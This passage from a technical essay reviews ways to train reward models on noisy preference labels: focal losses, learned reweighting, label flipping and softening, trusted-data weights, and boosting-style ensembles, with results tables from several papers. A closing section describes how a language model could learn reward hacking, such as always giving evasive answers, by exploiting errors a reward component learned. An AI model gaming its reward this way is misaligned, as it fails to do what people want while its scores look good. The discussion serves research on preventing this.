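The focal loss comes from image recognition, where it keeps a large number of easy examples from dominating training. It multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the label. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), a report on a family of reward models, tested it among several possible improvements on the Bradley-Terry loss. If p = σ(m) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, the focal loss is

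loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p,

where γ sets how strongly the loss discounts easy pairs.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a more cautious version, for a reward model trained on up to 2.4 million preference pairs:

loss = −(1 − 2 max(0, p − ½))^γ ln p.

Here the factor equals 1 whenever the model ranks a pair against its label, so misranked pairs keep their ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and only correctly ranked pairs lose influence. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart when γ is 2.

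| Margin m | Bradley-Terry | Focal loss | InternLM2's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| +0.5 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

InternLM2's version of the loss has its largest gradient on pairs that the model ranks correctly by a very small margin, where the gradient with respect to the margin reaches a magnitude of 1.19. Raising the margin on such a pair lowers both the log loss and the factor that multiplies it, so the total loss falls especially fast.

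Neither the ordinary focal loss nor InternLM2's version lets a single false label dominate training, as AdaBoost's exponential loss can. The difference from AdaBoost is much smaller for false labels as a group. Suppose a model scores the truly better response 2 points higher in every pair, and a quarter of the labels are false. The false labels then supply 71 percent of the total gradient magnitude under the Bradley-Terry loss, 94 percent under InternLM2's version of the focal loss, 95 percent under AdaBoost's loss and 99 percent under the ordinary focal loss. Reducing the gradient on easy pairs therefore increases the false labels' share about as much as increasing the gradient on misranked pairs does.

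A single model settles at the margin where the two groups balance, which is 0.94 with InternLM2's version of the focal loss and 1.10 with the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer who used a focal loss to train a second model on the first model's errors would start without this balance.

### Less weight for rejected labels

*FocalPO* (2025) reverses the focal factor, multiplying the loss by p^γ so that pairs the model ranks against their labels count less. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO gives each response an implicit score, equal to a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under a fixed reference model. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the difference between the two responses' scores. Evidence from DPO therefore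 concerns language models, and reward models may respond differently.

With a large γ, the formula can reduce a pair's weight and also train the model as if the pair's label were reversed. At γ = 1 the loss is −p ln p, which is highest at p = 0.37, a margin of −0.54. Below that margin the loss falls as p falls, so training pushes the scores further away from the label. At γ = 0.1 this happens only below a margin of about −10.

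Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, tested a similar rule. They flipped 20, 30 or 40 percent of the labels in a dataset of Reddit summaries and another of HH-RLHF dialogues, then trained Llama-2-7B on the altered data with DPO. In one version they weighted each pair's loss by p, which makes the force on a pair p(1 − p), the same as under the sigmoid loss that Carvalho and colleagues used for search rankings.

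Their main method learns the weights. A small network takes the difference and the sum of a pair's two implicit scores and returns a weight between 0 and 1. It needs no trusted labels, because it learns from the consistency of the language model's judgments:

1. Weight a batch of training pairs with the current network and make a trial update of the language model.
2. Translate the prompts of some other pairs into Chinese and back into English.
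3. Check whether the updated model prefers the same response as before the translation, using only pairs on which it is at least 60 percent sure.
4. Adjust the network so that its weights lead to more consistent judgments.
5. Update the language model for real, with the new weights.

Qu and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could measure the average weights of flipped and unflipped pairs. The effective flip rates below follow from those averages and count only the deliberate flips. The last two columns give the method's win rate minus its loss rate against ordinary DPO, in percentage points. GPT-5.1 judged the answers to 800 prompts.

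| Dataset and flip rate | Weight, unflipped | Weight, flipped | Effective flip rate | Lead, learned weights | Lead, weight p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10% | 48 | 44 |
| Summaries, 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20% | 53 | 53 |
| Summaries, 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33% | 50 | 37 |
| HH-RLHF, 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15% | 45 | 45 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24% | 61 | 49 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39% | 24 | 20 |

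The learned weights lower the effective flip rate in every row, whereas AdaBoost's update raises it. Weighting by p alone beat ordinary DPO in all six settings but matched the learned weights in only two. When a quarter or more of the labels are wrong, a pair that the model ranks opposite to its label evidently harms DPO training more often than it helps.

The gap in weight between flipped and unflipped pairs narrows as noise rises, from 0.38 to 0.15 on the summaries and from 0.15 to 0.02 on HH-RLHF. With ideal weights, it would widen. Qu and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the right weights lead to the same model as clean labels would. Suppose 90 percent of clean labels for a pair would favor the same response. By their formula, a label for that response should weigh 3.2 times as much as a contrary one if 20 percent of labels are flipped, and 6.5 times as much if 40 percent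 are. On the summaries, the measured ratio between unflipped and flipped pairs instead fell from 2.2 to 1.4. The network weights labels using the language model's own scores, and more false labels make those scores less reliable while also leaving more for the weights to correct.

Qu and colleagues trained the same network on clean preference labels instead of consistency, but this did not solve the problem. The lead on HH-RLHF at 40 percent noise was 23 points. Part of the difficulty is that HH-RLHF already contains labeling errors, and flipping a wrong label makes it right.

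The experiment doesn't show whether the weighting reduces accuracy when labels are good, because the lowest flip rate tested was 20 percent, on top of the natural errors. BrownBoost's rule for discarding rejected labels did reduce accuracy on clean data.

### Training on the misranked pairs alone

A more direct test for reward models is to train one only on the pairs that other models get wrong. The first version of *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did this on HH-RLHF, using the ten reward models whose average margin, which the paper calls preference strength, was negative on a quarter of the pairs. In a pair with a strength of −5.86, the annotator had preferred the answer "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test. In a pair with a strength of 0.003, both responses asked the user what kind of running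 they had in mind.

Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, the models trained on the two weakest groups did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The other six groups produced good models. The strongest group did not produce the best one, because its model quickly reached zero training loss by learning superficial patterns. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with halves of HH-RLHF. Their reward models learned faster and generalized better from the half with the lowest loss than from the half with the highest loss or the half whose loss fluctuated most.

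Much of this effect comes from how the pairs were selected, so the results are weaker evidence than they appear that training on misranked pairs misleads a reward model. The ten models predict most validation labels correctly. A model trained on pairs chosen because their labels contradict the ten models' predictions will tend to contradict those predictions on the validation set too, and so get most of the validation labels wrong. This would happen even if every chosen label were right and reflected some rare but valid consideration.

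The comparison with GPT-4 is more informative. On the 500 validation pairs with the lowest strength, GPT-4 agreed with the human label only 16 percent of the time. If GPT-4 is right, 84 percent of these labels are false, compared with the 65 percent calculated earlier for a typical model's apparent errors. A higher share is plausible because these are the pairs the reward models rejected most confidently. But GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' preferences, such as a preference for longer answers.

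### Dropping, flipping and softening

Developers can drop suspicious pairs, flip their labels or soften their labels. Wang and colleagues tested dropping only indirectly, by training on progressively larger subsets of pairs, and found that the low-strength pairs did harm. They examined flipping and softening more closely.

Wang and colleagues report in the published version that flipping the labels of the lowest 20 percent of pairs and training on those pairs alone gave performance comparable to that of normal data. These pairs therefore contain usable information, which is lost if they are dropped. By the rule of thumb for flipped labels, a group with 16 percent false labels after flipping is worth about 45 percent as many clean pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the labels of pairs near zero strength 54 percent of the time, so those pairs are worth less than 1 percent as many clean pairs, whether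 or not they are flipped.

Flipping every misranked pair would be a mistake because the new labels would be the model's own predictions. In the set of 2,000 pairs with a flip rate of 25 percent, a model that is right on 85 percent of the pairs would lower the share of false labels to 15 percent, but every false label would be an error that the model already makes. A second model trained on these labels could learn nothing that corrects the first. Wang and colleagues flipped only the lowest 10 percent when they trained on the whole dataset.

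Softening, or label smoothing, tells the model that a label is probably right instead of certainly right. With a smoothing parameter α, the loss is

loss = −(1 − α) ln σ(m) − α ln σ(−m).

With a softened label, the force on the pair becomes (1 − α) − σ(m). At a margin of −3, raising α from 0 to 0.2 reduces the force only from 0.95 to 0.75, so softening does little to weaken a false label's initial effect. It does limit how closely the model fits a false label, because the force reaches zero at a margin of 1.39. Setting α to 1 flips the label.

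Wang and colleagues applied flipping and softening, with α at 0.05 and 0.2, to the lowest 10 percent of HH-RLHF. In both cases accuracy rose faster than in ordinary training and stayed stable, whereas an ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell. On the original validation labels, the ordinary model peaked higher than the corrected ones. That advantage disappeared on validation labels from GPT-4, so a developer who chose a model by its accuracy on the noisy original labels would have picked the wrong one.

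Wang and colleagues softened only suspicious labels, and that restriction matters. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, a version of DPO that softens all labels equally performed worse than ordinary DPO at every flip rate on both datasets.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train language models, and GPT-4 judged the outputs on 100 prompts per category. Against the language model trained with an ordinary reward model, the one trained with flipping won 66 comparisons and lost 10 on harmlessness, but won 20 and lost 20 on helpfulness. On Reddit summaries, where only 15 percent of the pairs had negative strength, it won 53 and lost 42, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that the worst noise in HH-RLHF is in the responses to harmful prompts.

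The most successful method tested combines flipping and softening. It replaces each label with a target probability of σ(strength), where strength is the ten models' average margin for the pair. A pair with a strength of −3 gets a target of 5 percent, which nearly reverses the label, and a pair near zero gets about 50 percent. This method won 69 comparisons and lost 7 on harmlessness, won 24 and lost 16 on helpfulness, and won 64 and lost 28 on summaries. The loss is lowest when the new model's margin equals the ten models' average, so the new model in effect copies the ensemble, including any bias that all ten models learned from the annotators.

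Another of their methods does nearly the reverse of boosting, training the new model toward a larger margin on pairs that the ten models ranked confidently as labeled. The usual form of such a loss subtracts the target from the margin inside σ. When the new model scores both responses equally, the gradient with respect to the margin then has size 0.95 for a pair with a strength of +3 and 0.05 for one with −3. (The printed formula subtracts the target outside the logarithm, where it would not affect training.) This method beat ordinary training by 65 wins to 25 on summaries and 22 to 6 on harmlessness, where most comparisons were tied.

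Reversing labels is safer when evidence other than the margin also indicates that they are wrong. In Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues improved a reward model by reversing the labels of rejected pairs, which they identified partly with language-model judges. A judge that reads both responses can detect a security hole that the reward model missed.

### Weights from trusted data

A small set of trusted labels can also provide information that the margin lacks. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use it to measure whether each training pair helps or hurts the finished reward model:

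1. Give every training pair a weight of 1 and train a reward model.
2. Calculate how a slight increase in each pair's weight would have changed the model's loss on the trusted set. This requires a derivative through the training process itself.
3. Raise the weights of the pairs that would have lowered that loss, and lower the others, but not below zero.
4. Train again with the new weights, and repeat.

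This rule can raise or lower the weight of a misranked pair. If the trusted set includes some comparisons decided by security holes, correctly labeled pairs about security can gain weight while mislabeled pairs with the same margin lose weight, which is impossible under a rule based only on the margin.

Driss and colleagues trained a reward model with half a billion parameters on 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Their trusted set was 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and coding, labeled by qualified people or automatic checks. On separate test pairs of the same kind, reweighting lowered the Bradley-Terry loss from 0.663 with equal weights to 0.557. A model that gives both responses in every pair the same score has a loss of 0.693, so the model trained with equal weights had either learned little that applied to these subjects or was too confident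 about them.

The loss can fall because the model orders more pairs correctly or because its margins shrink. A model that ranks 75 percent of pairs correctly has a loss of 0.66 if all its margins have a size of 2.25, and of 0.56 if they have a size of 1.10, so the whole improvement could in principle come from smaller margins. Another experiment shows that the order improves too. Driss and colleagues used reward models to rank chatbots that were not in the training data and compared the result with the ranking from human votes. Over nine splits of the data, the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.88, and to 0.95 when they chose the weights for this purpose.

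Noise is only one reason a pair may be unhelpful, and much of the gain on science questions probably comes from finding relevant pairs. Driss and colleagues ran a test that bears more directly on false labels, mixing in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. Performance under equal weighting fell, most of all when human data were scarce. Learned weights restored performance in almost all cases, and the weights on the bots' comparisons fell during the procedure.

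Driss and colleagues got much worse results when they measured the effect of training on a pair over only one or a few steps. Boosting and the focal losses don't consider this effect over even one step, because they set a pair's weight from its current margin.

The full procedure takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't have to be repeated for every model. Driss and colleagues fitted a simple rule that predicts a pair's weight from embeddings of its text. The rule also improved models of up to 7 billion parameters and worked on pairs that weren't used to fit it. For every total number of trusted pairs they tried, it was best to reserve 250 for setting the weights and add the rest to the training data.

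Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use trusted labels to estimate how likely each label is to be false. Each label rates a single response as good or bad. To simulate errors, they kept 5 percent of the training labels as trusted and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied by response. A small network learns to estimate two flip rates for each response, one for each direction of error, by matching the corrected labels to trusted labels on similar responses. The reward model trains on a corrected loss whose average over the possible flips equals the loss on the true label.

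This correction gives doubtful labels more influence, not less. If both flip rates are h and m is the score in favor of the recorded label, the force changes from 1 − σ(m) to

(1 − h)/(1 − 2h) − σ(m).

At m = 0, this weight is 0.5 for a perfectly reliable label, 1.0 at a flip rate of 25 percent and 2.5 at 40 percent. True labels receive the same increase and outnumber the false ones, so the errors cancel on average. With only one label per response, they can cancel only across similar responses, and rare kinds of response may have too few similar examples.

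Pan and colleagues compared the methods by R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that a model explains. A model with an R² of zero does no better than one that always predicts the average label.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Weights learned from each example's loss (MW-Net) | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate for all | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
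| Corrected loss, separate flip rates | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

MW-Net also uses the trusted labels, but it sets each weight from the loss alone. This may be why it helped less than estimating flip rates from the content of the response. CleanRM's lead depends partly on the measure, since several competitors had a smaller average absolute error on each dataset. Pan and colleagues have not extended the correction to pairs, which would require estimating the flip rate of a comparison from the content of both responses.

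## Reward models trained in sequence on earlier errors

Nobody appears to have published an AdaBoost-style reward model trained on human preferences that tracks how much weight the mislabeled pairs gain. One method does train reward models in sequence, each on the error that the earlier ones left. Related systems boost language models on tokens or correct a robot's reward function, and of all these only the robotics work tests wrong labels. (Despite the name, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, generate synthetic preference pairs at Google, which is not boosting in this sense and has no connection with Mazuelas and Álvarez's algorithm.)

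### Reward models fitted to the remaining error

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, come closest to boosting a reward model on human preferences. They want a small group of reward models that disagree as often as annotators do. If 70 percent of annotators prefer a response, reward models holding 70 percent of the group's weight should prefer it too. The label on a pair is therefore the share of annotators who chose the first response. The procedure is:

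1. Train one reward model to predict these shares.
2. For each pair, take the annotators' share and subtract the weighted share of existing models that prefer the first response. The difference is the residual.
3. Train a new reward model so that σ(d) comes as close as possible to the residual, where d is its score for the first response minus its score for the second.
4. Recompute the weights of all the models to minimize the squared error, and go back to step 2.

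Since σ(d) lies between 0 and 1 but a residual can be negative, the value that training pushes σ(d) toward depends on which response comes first. Averaged over both orders, the best value of σ(d) is ½ plus the residual. Suppose three of four annotators prefer response A and the first model also picks A. The residual is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so the next model's target is 0.25. That model therefore favors B, which gives some weight to the one annotator who disagreed.

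With only one label per pair, the same rule would concentrate on noise. A pair that the first model ranks as labeled has a residual of zero, which trains the next model to score the two responses equally. Only pairs that the first model ranks opposite to their labels would push the next model to rank one response above the other, and in the earlier example with a flip rate of 25 percent, 65 percent of those are mislabeled. Using several annotators per pair reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If three in four people would prefer A, one annotator's label typically differs from that share by 43 percentage points, and the average of four annotators' labels by 22.

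Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models in sequence on each of four datasets, using Llama-3-8B. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to match the vote shares better than a single model that always picks the majority's choice, and the gains tapered off at around six. That baseline is weak on two of the datasets. When the average majority is below 75 percent, predicting an even split on every pair has a lower squared error than always picking the majority's choice. The average majority is 63 percent on MultiPref and 74 percent on HelpSteer2, so two reward models that disagreed on every pair would have beaten the baseline there. The result on Reddit summaries, where the average majority is 84 percent, is better evidence that the later models learned something. A single Bradley-Terry model that predicts probabilities would have been a stronger baseline on all four datasets.

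Halpern and colleagues also found that the models in a group rank responses differently, which they take as a sign of distinct preferences. Models that had fitted different random errors would also differ, and the main experiments include no flipped labels that could help distinguish the two explanations. Their rule for discarding outliers would not help either, because it removes a model only if it disagrees with annotators at least twice as often as the best possible model does. On MultiPref and HelpSteer2, twice the best possible model's disagreement rate is above 50 percent, so a model that ranked pairs at random would stay in the group.

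### Boosted language models

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, adapted AdaBoost to language models that answer questions. They give a weight to every token of every answer:

1. Measure the share q of answer tokens that the language model gets wrong before fine-tuning.
2. Draw tokens in proportion to their weights, put them back into their sentences, and train a new model on the drawn tokens only.
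3. Compute the new model's weighted error e, and stop if it is not below q.
4. Multiply the weight of each token the model got wrong by (1 − e)/e × q/(1 − q), then rescale all weights to sum to 1. The logarithm of this factor is the model's vote.
5. Repeat for at most five models. To write an answer, add up the models' token probabilities, each multiplied by its vote.

After step 4, the tokens that the model got wrong hold a fraction q of the total weight, where q is the original language model's error rate. AdaBoost uses one half instead, so the update is gentler than AdaBoost's if the original model errs on only 30 percent of tokens. A reward model wouldn't get this gentler update, because its scoring layer ranks about half of all pairs correctly before training, which makes q about one half.

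With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, going from a single model to five with unequal votes raised accuracy from 54.0 to 57.0 percent on ARC, a set of science questions, and from 81.3 to 85.2 percent on Quartz, which tests qualitative reasoning. When all five had equal votes, accuracy was 52.8 and 76.0 percent, lower than with a single model. The later models were therefore probably weaker than the first, and the unequal votes limited how much they lowered accuracy.

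Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AdaBoost can perform poorly on noisy data, but they add no wrong answers in their main experiments and leave reward models to future work. In some tests, they trained the boosted models only on easy questions. For ARC and Quartz, these were the questions on which models trained on other parts of the data made few errors. This filter would remove many false labels before boosting began.

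In the system that Chen, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *LLMBOOST*, describe, each new language model reads the internal states of its predecessor. It trains on every token with the ordinary loss, plus an extra loss wherever the predecessor chose a wrong token:

extra loss = −ln σ(β × (ln p(recorded token) − ln p(predecessor's token))),

where p is the new model's probability for a token and β sets the strength. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the recorded token as the winner. If the recorded answer is false and the predecessor had the right one, the extra loss teaches the new model to make the right answer less likely. The logistic function limits the pressure from any one token, and the ordinary loss keeps the other tokens in play.

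On arithmetic problems, adding a second model to the chain raised average accuracy across four base models by 3.2 points, and adding a third raised it by another 0.4. The real errors that a successor can fix seem to run out quickly, whereas false labels would remain for the third model to learn. Chen and colleagues did not add label noise in their main experiments. Their proof that a further model lowers the error assumes that its corrections are mostly valid, which false labels make less likely.

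### A correction on top of a fixed reward

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) tested wrong preference labels in simulated robot tasks. They start from a fixed reward, called the prior, which can be a hand-written formula, code from a language model, or a function learned from demonstrations. A small neural network then learns a correction between −1 and +1 for each time step. It trains on all preference pairs, with the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of prior and correction. This loss limits the weight of a misranked pair.

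The table shows how often a simulated robot arm succeeded in pressing a button after training with wrong labels.

| Reward | 10% of labels wrong | 15% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences only | 16% | 2% |
| Hand-written prior plus correction | 99% | 46% |
| Prior from a language model plus correction | 91% | 49% |
| Prior from demonstrations plus correction | 47% | 29% |

The prior helped a lot, most likely because no false preference label had influenced it. A boosted reward model doesn't have this advantage, because its first component learns from the same labels as the rest. The limit on the correction can't explain the result by itself, because when Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a prior, the correction overturned it completely and the robot still reached a success rate of 100 percent.

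Even with a prior, success fell sharply when 15 percent of the labels were wrong, which is the low end of the error range for human annotators. The test covered only one task, and a program supplied the labels. In a separate trial, five volunteers made 400 comparisons, and the version with a prior learned faster than one without, but nobody measured how many of the volunteers' labels were wrong.

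### When a component fits every pair

AdaBoost is designed for components that make mistakes on their training data. A large language model can fit every pair after enough passes over the data, and AdaBoost's formulas then no longer work. A component's vote is 2.3 at a weighted error of 1 percent and 4.6 at 0.01 percent, and it grows without limit as the error approaches zero. At zero error, there are no misranked pairs left to upweight, so boosting ends after one round with a component that has reproduced every false label.

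The errors must then come from pairs that the component did not train on. A developer could get them by cross-validation:

1. Divide the prompts into five groups, so that no response appears in more than one.
2. For each group, train a copy of the component on the other four and record how it ranks the pairs in the remaining group.
3. Compute the error, the vote and the new weights from these recorded rankings.

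This puts the false labels back among the errors, and the effective flip rate rises as before. In the example with a 25 percent flip rate and 85 percent clean accuracy, the first component's vote is 0.37.

Setting each component's vote from its error on held-out pairs, rather than training pairs, protects against random label errors. Suppose the second component memorizes false labels but ranks new pairs just as the first one did. Its weighted error on held-out pairs is exactly 50 percent, so its vote is zero. If it instead corrects a third of the first component's real mistakes and changes nothing else, its weighted error is about 45 percent and its vote is 0.10. The reweighting would then mostly waste training effort instead of damaging the model. These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment, and the protection doesn't extend to biases that annotators share, because a component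 can predict biased labels on new pairs as well as on old ones.

Five-fold cross-validation needs five training runs per round, each on 80 percent of the data. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, doubling the training data raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points, so leaving out a fifth should lower accuracy by only about a third of a point. It would take less compute to pass over the data once and record how the model ranks each pair just before training on it, but the earliest rankings would come from a barely trained model.

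### How readily reward models memorize

*Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes reward models that memorized their training data so heavily that performance collapsed on a second pass over it. The developers therefore made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples, relabeled by an ensemble of reward models, and then trained on about 350,000 higher-quality ones. When the ensemble's label for a pair contradicted the human annotation, they moved the pair from the higher-quality set to the lower-quality one. Boosting would instead have given such pairs more weight in the later stage.

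Such a collapse is not inevitable. *Beyond Binary Preferences* trained for five passes, with regularization to discourage extreme solutions, and its reward model lost accuracy only gradually as more labels were randomized. Models trained with DPO are also slow to fit labels that contradict their initial rankings. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that, when overfitting began, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF had reversed its ranking on fewer than 10 percent of the pairs it initially misranked. Stopping early would therefore prevent the model from learning most false labels, but would also leave most of its real mistakes uncorrected.

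*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) concludes that reward models mainly memorize high-margin pairs and suggests designing losses that make them memorize more low-margin pairs. If the low-margin pairs are also the ones annotators find close, they are the most often mislabeled, so such a loss would need to be tested on data with false labels. None of these findings shows how quickly a reward model memorizes pairs with flipped labels.

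Smaller components have less capacity to memorize labels. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) builds parallel ensembles whose members share one language model and differ only in a final linear layer or a small set of added parameters called an adapter. It first trains the shared language model on part of the preference data and then trains the members on the rest. A boosted reward model could use the same design, with frozen features trained without the labels used to train the components.

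A linear layer can memorize a small dataset. Llama-3-8B represents a response by 4,096 numbers, and a linear layer applied to them can in principle match any set of labels on up to 4,096 pairs of unrelated responses. The Reddit dataset in Halpern and colleagues' experiments has only 3,217 pairs. With 100,000 pairs, a linear layer could not fit random labels, and AdaBoost's training error would stay well above zero.

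### Checks that separate noise from real error

A developer who boosts a reward model can't tell from its training error whether a later component has learned a missing pattern or labeling mistakes. Three checks could help, though nobody seems to have applied them together to a boosted reward model.

The most direct check is to flip a small random share of the labels and follow the weight of those pairs from round to round. The measured weights need a correction for labels that were already wrong, because at a natural flip rate of 25 percent, a quarter of the deliberate flips turn a false label into a true one. After the first update in the running example, the flipped pairs would on average weigh 1.28 times as much as the others, although mislabeled pairs actually weigh 1.65 times as much as correctly labeled ones. This check measures only the amplification of random errors, not of shared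 biases.

A developer can check whether a component corrects real mistakes by having careful annotators relabel a sample of pairs. Each component should be tested separately, because the combined model can score well on the strength of its first component even if the second is useless. The most informative pairs are those the earlier components still misrank under the new labels, but finding them takes a lot of relabeling. If 65 percent of apparent errors are false labels, annotators must recheck about 2,900 apparent errors to find 1,000 real ones. Even with 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on a component's accuracy is about three percentage points.

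When the data include annotator identities, the developer can also train two copies of a later component, each on labels from a separate group of annotators, and compare how they rank new pairs. Random labeling errors differ between the groups, so copies that have learned only those errors should agree no more often than two copies trained on shuffled labels. That baseline may be well above 50 percent, because all the copies start from the same language model.

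The table gives the results one would expect from a component that has learned only one thing.

| What the component learned | Held-out vote | Accuracy on confirmed mistakes of earlier components | Agreement between annotator groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | Near zero | No better than chance | At the baseline |
| A bias that annotators share | Positive | Low where the bias decides | Above the baseline |
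| A real pattern that was missing | Positive | Above chance | Above the baseline |

Unlike the votes and the agreement between groups, the relabeled pairs can show whether a pattern is real or a shared bias, but only if the people who relabel them don't have the same bias.

### From a fitted error to the language model

A component that has learned from false labels can do more harm once a language model trains against the combined score. The component's vote depends on how many pairs it ranks correctly, not on how large its scores are. Suppose many of the false labels favored evasive answers such as "That's a tough one", the example from HH-RLHF. The first component has a vote of 0.37 and scores an evasive answer 1 point below a real answer. The second has a vote of 0.10 but scores the evasive answer 5 points above the real one. The combined score then favors the evasive answer by 0.50 −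 0.37 = 0.13.

If evasive answers are rare in the test data, accuracy hardly changes. But the language model writes its own responses and can learn to always give evasive answers. This would be reward hacking, where a model raises its reward without doing what people wanted. Limiting each component's score to between −1 and +1, as Cao and colleagues limit their correction, would help in this example because the second component could then contribute at most 0.20, too little to outweigh the first.

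False labels are probably more dangerous when they happen to share a feature that the language model can easily produce. If a component has instead memorized a false label through the exact wording of two responses, the language model would have to write nearly the same text to benefit. In Halpern and colleagues' design, each reward model trains its own language model, so a component that had learned such a shared feature would pass it on in full, with no other component to counteract it.

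Experiments with single reward models support parts of this account. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, continued optimization against the reward model eventually produced summaries that it scored higher but people liked less, though the experiment didn't isolate the effect of wrong labels. Wang and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. When they had suppressed incorrect and ambiguous preferences in the reward model's training, the language model moved away from the original steadily, and the predictability of its text did not fluctuate drastically. Fitting a reward model to noise therefore seems to make later training less stable.

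No one has tested whether the false labels a boosted component learns from affect the behavior of a language model trained against the reward model. A developer could test this by training one language model against the first component alone and another against the full sum, then asking people to compare their responses. The developer could also record how much each component contributes to the rise in reward. If most of the rise came from late components with small votes, and people judged the responses to be the same or worse, the language model would probably be exploiting errors that those components had learned.
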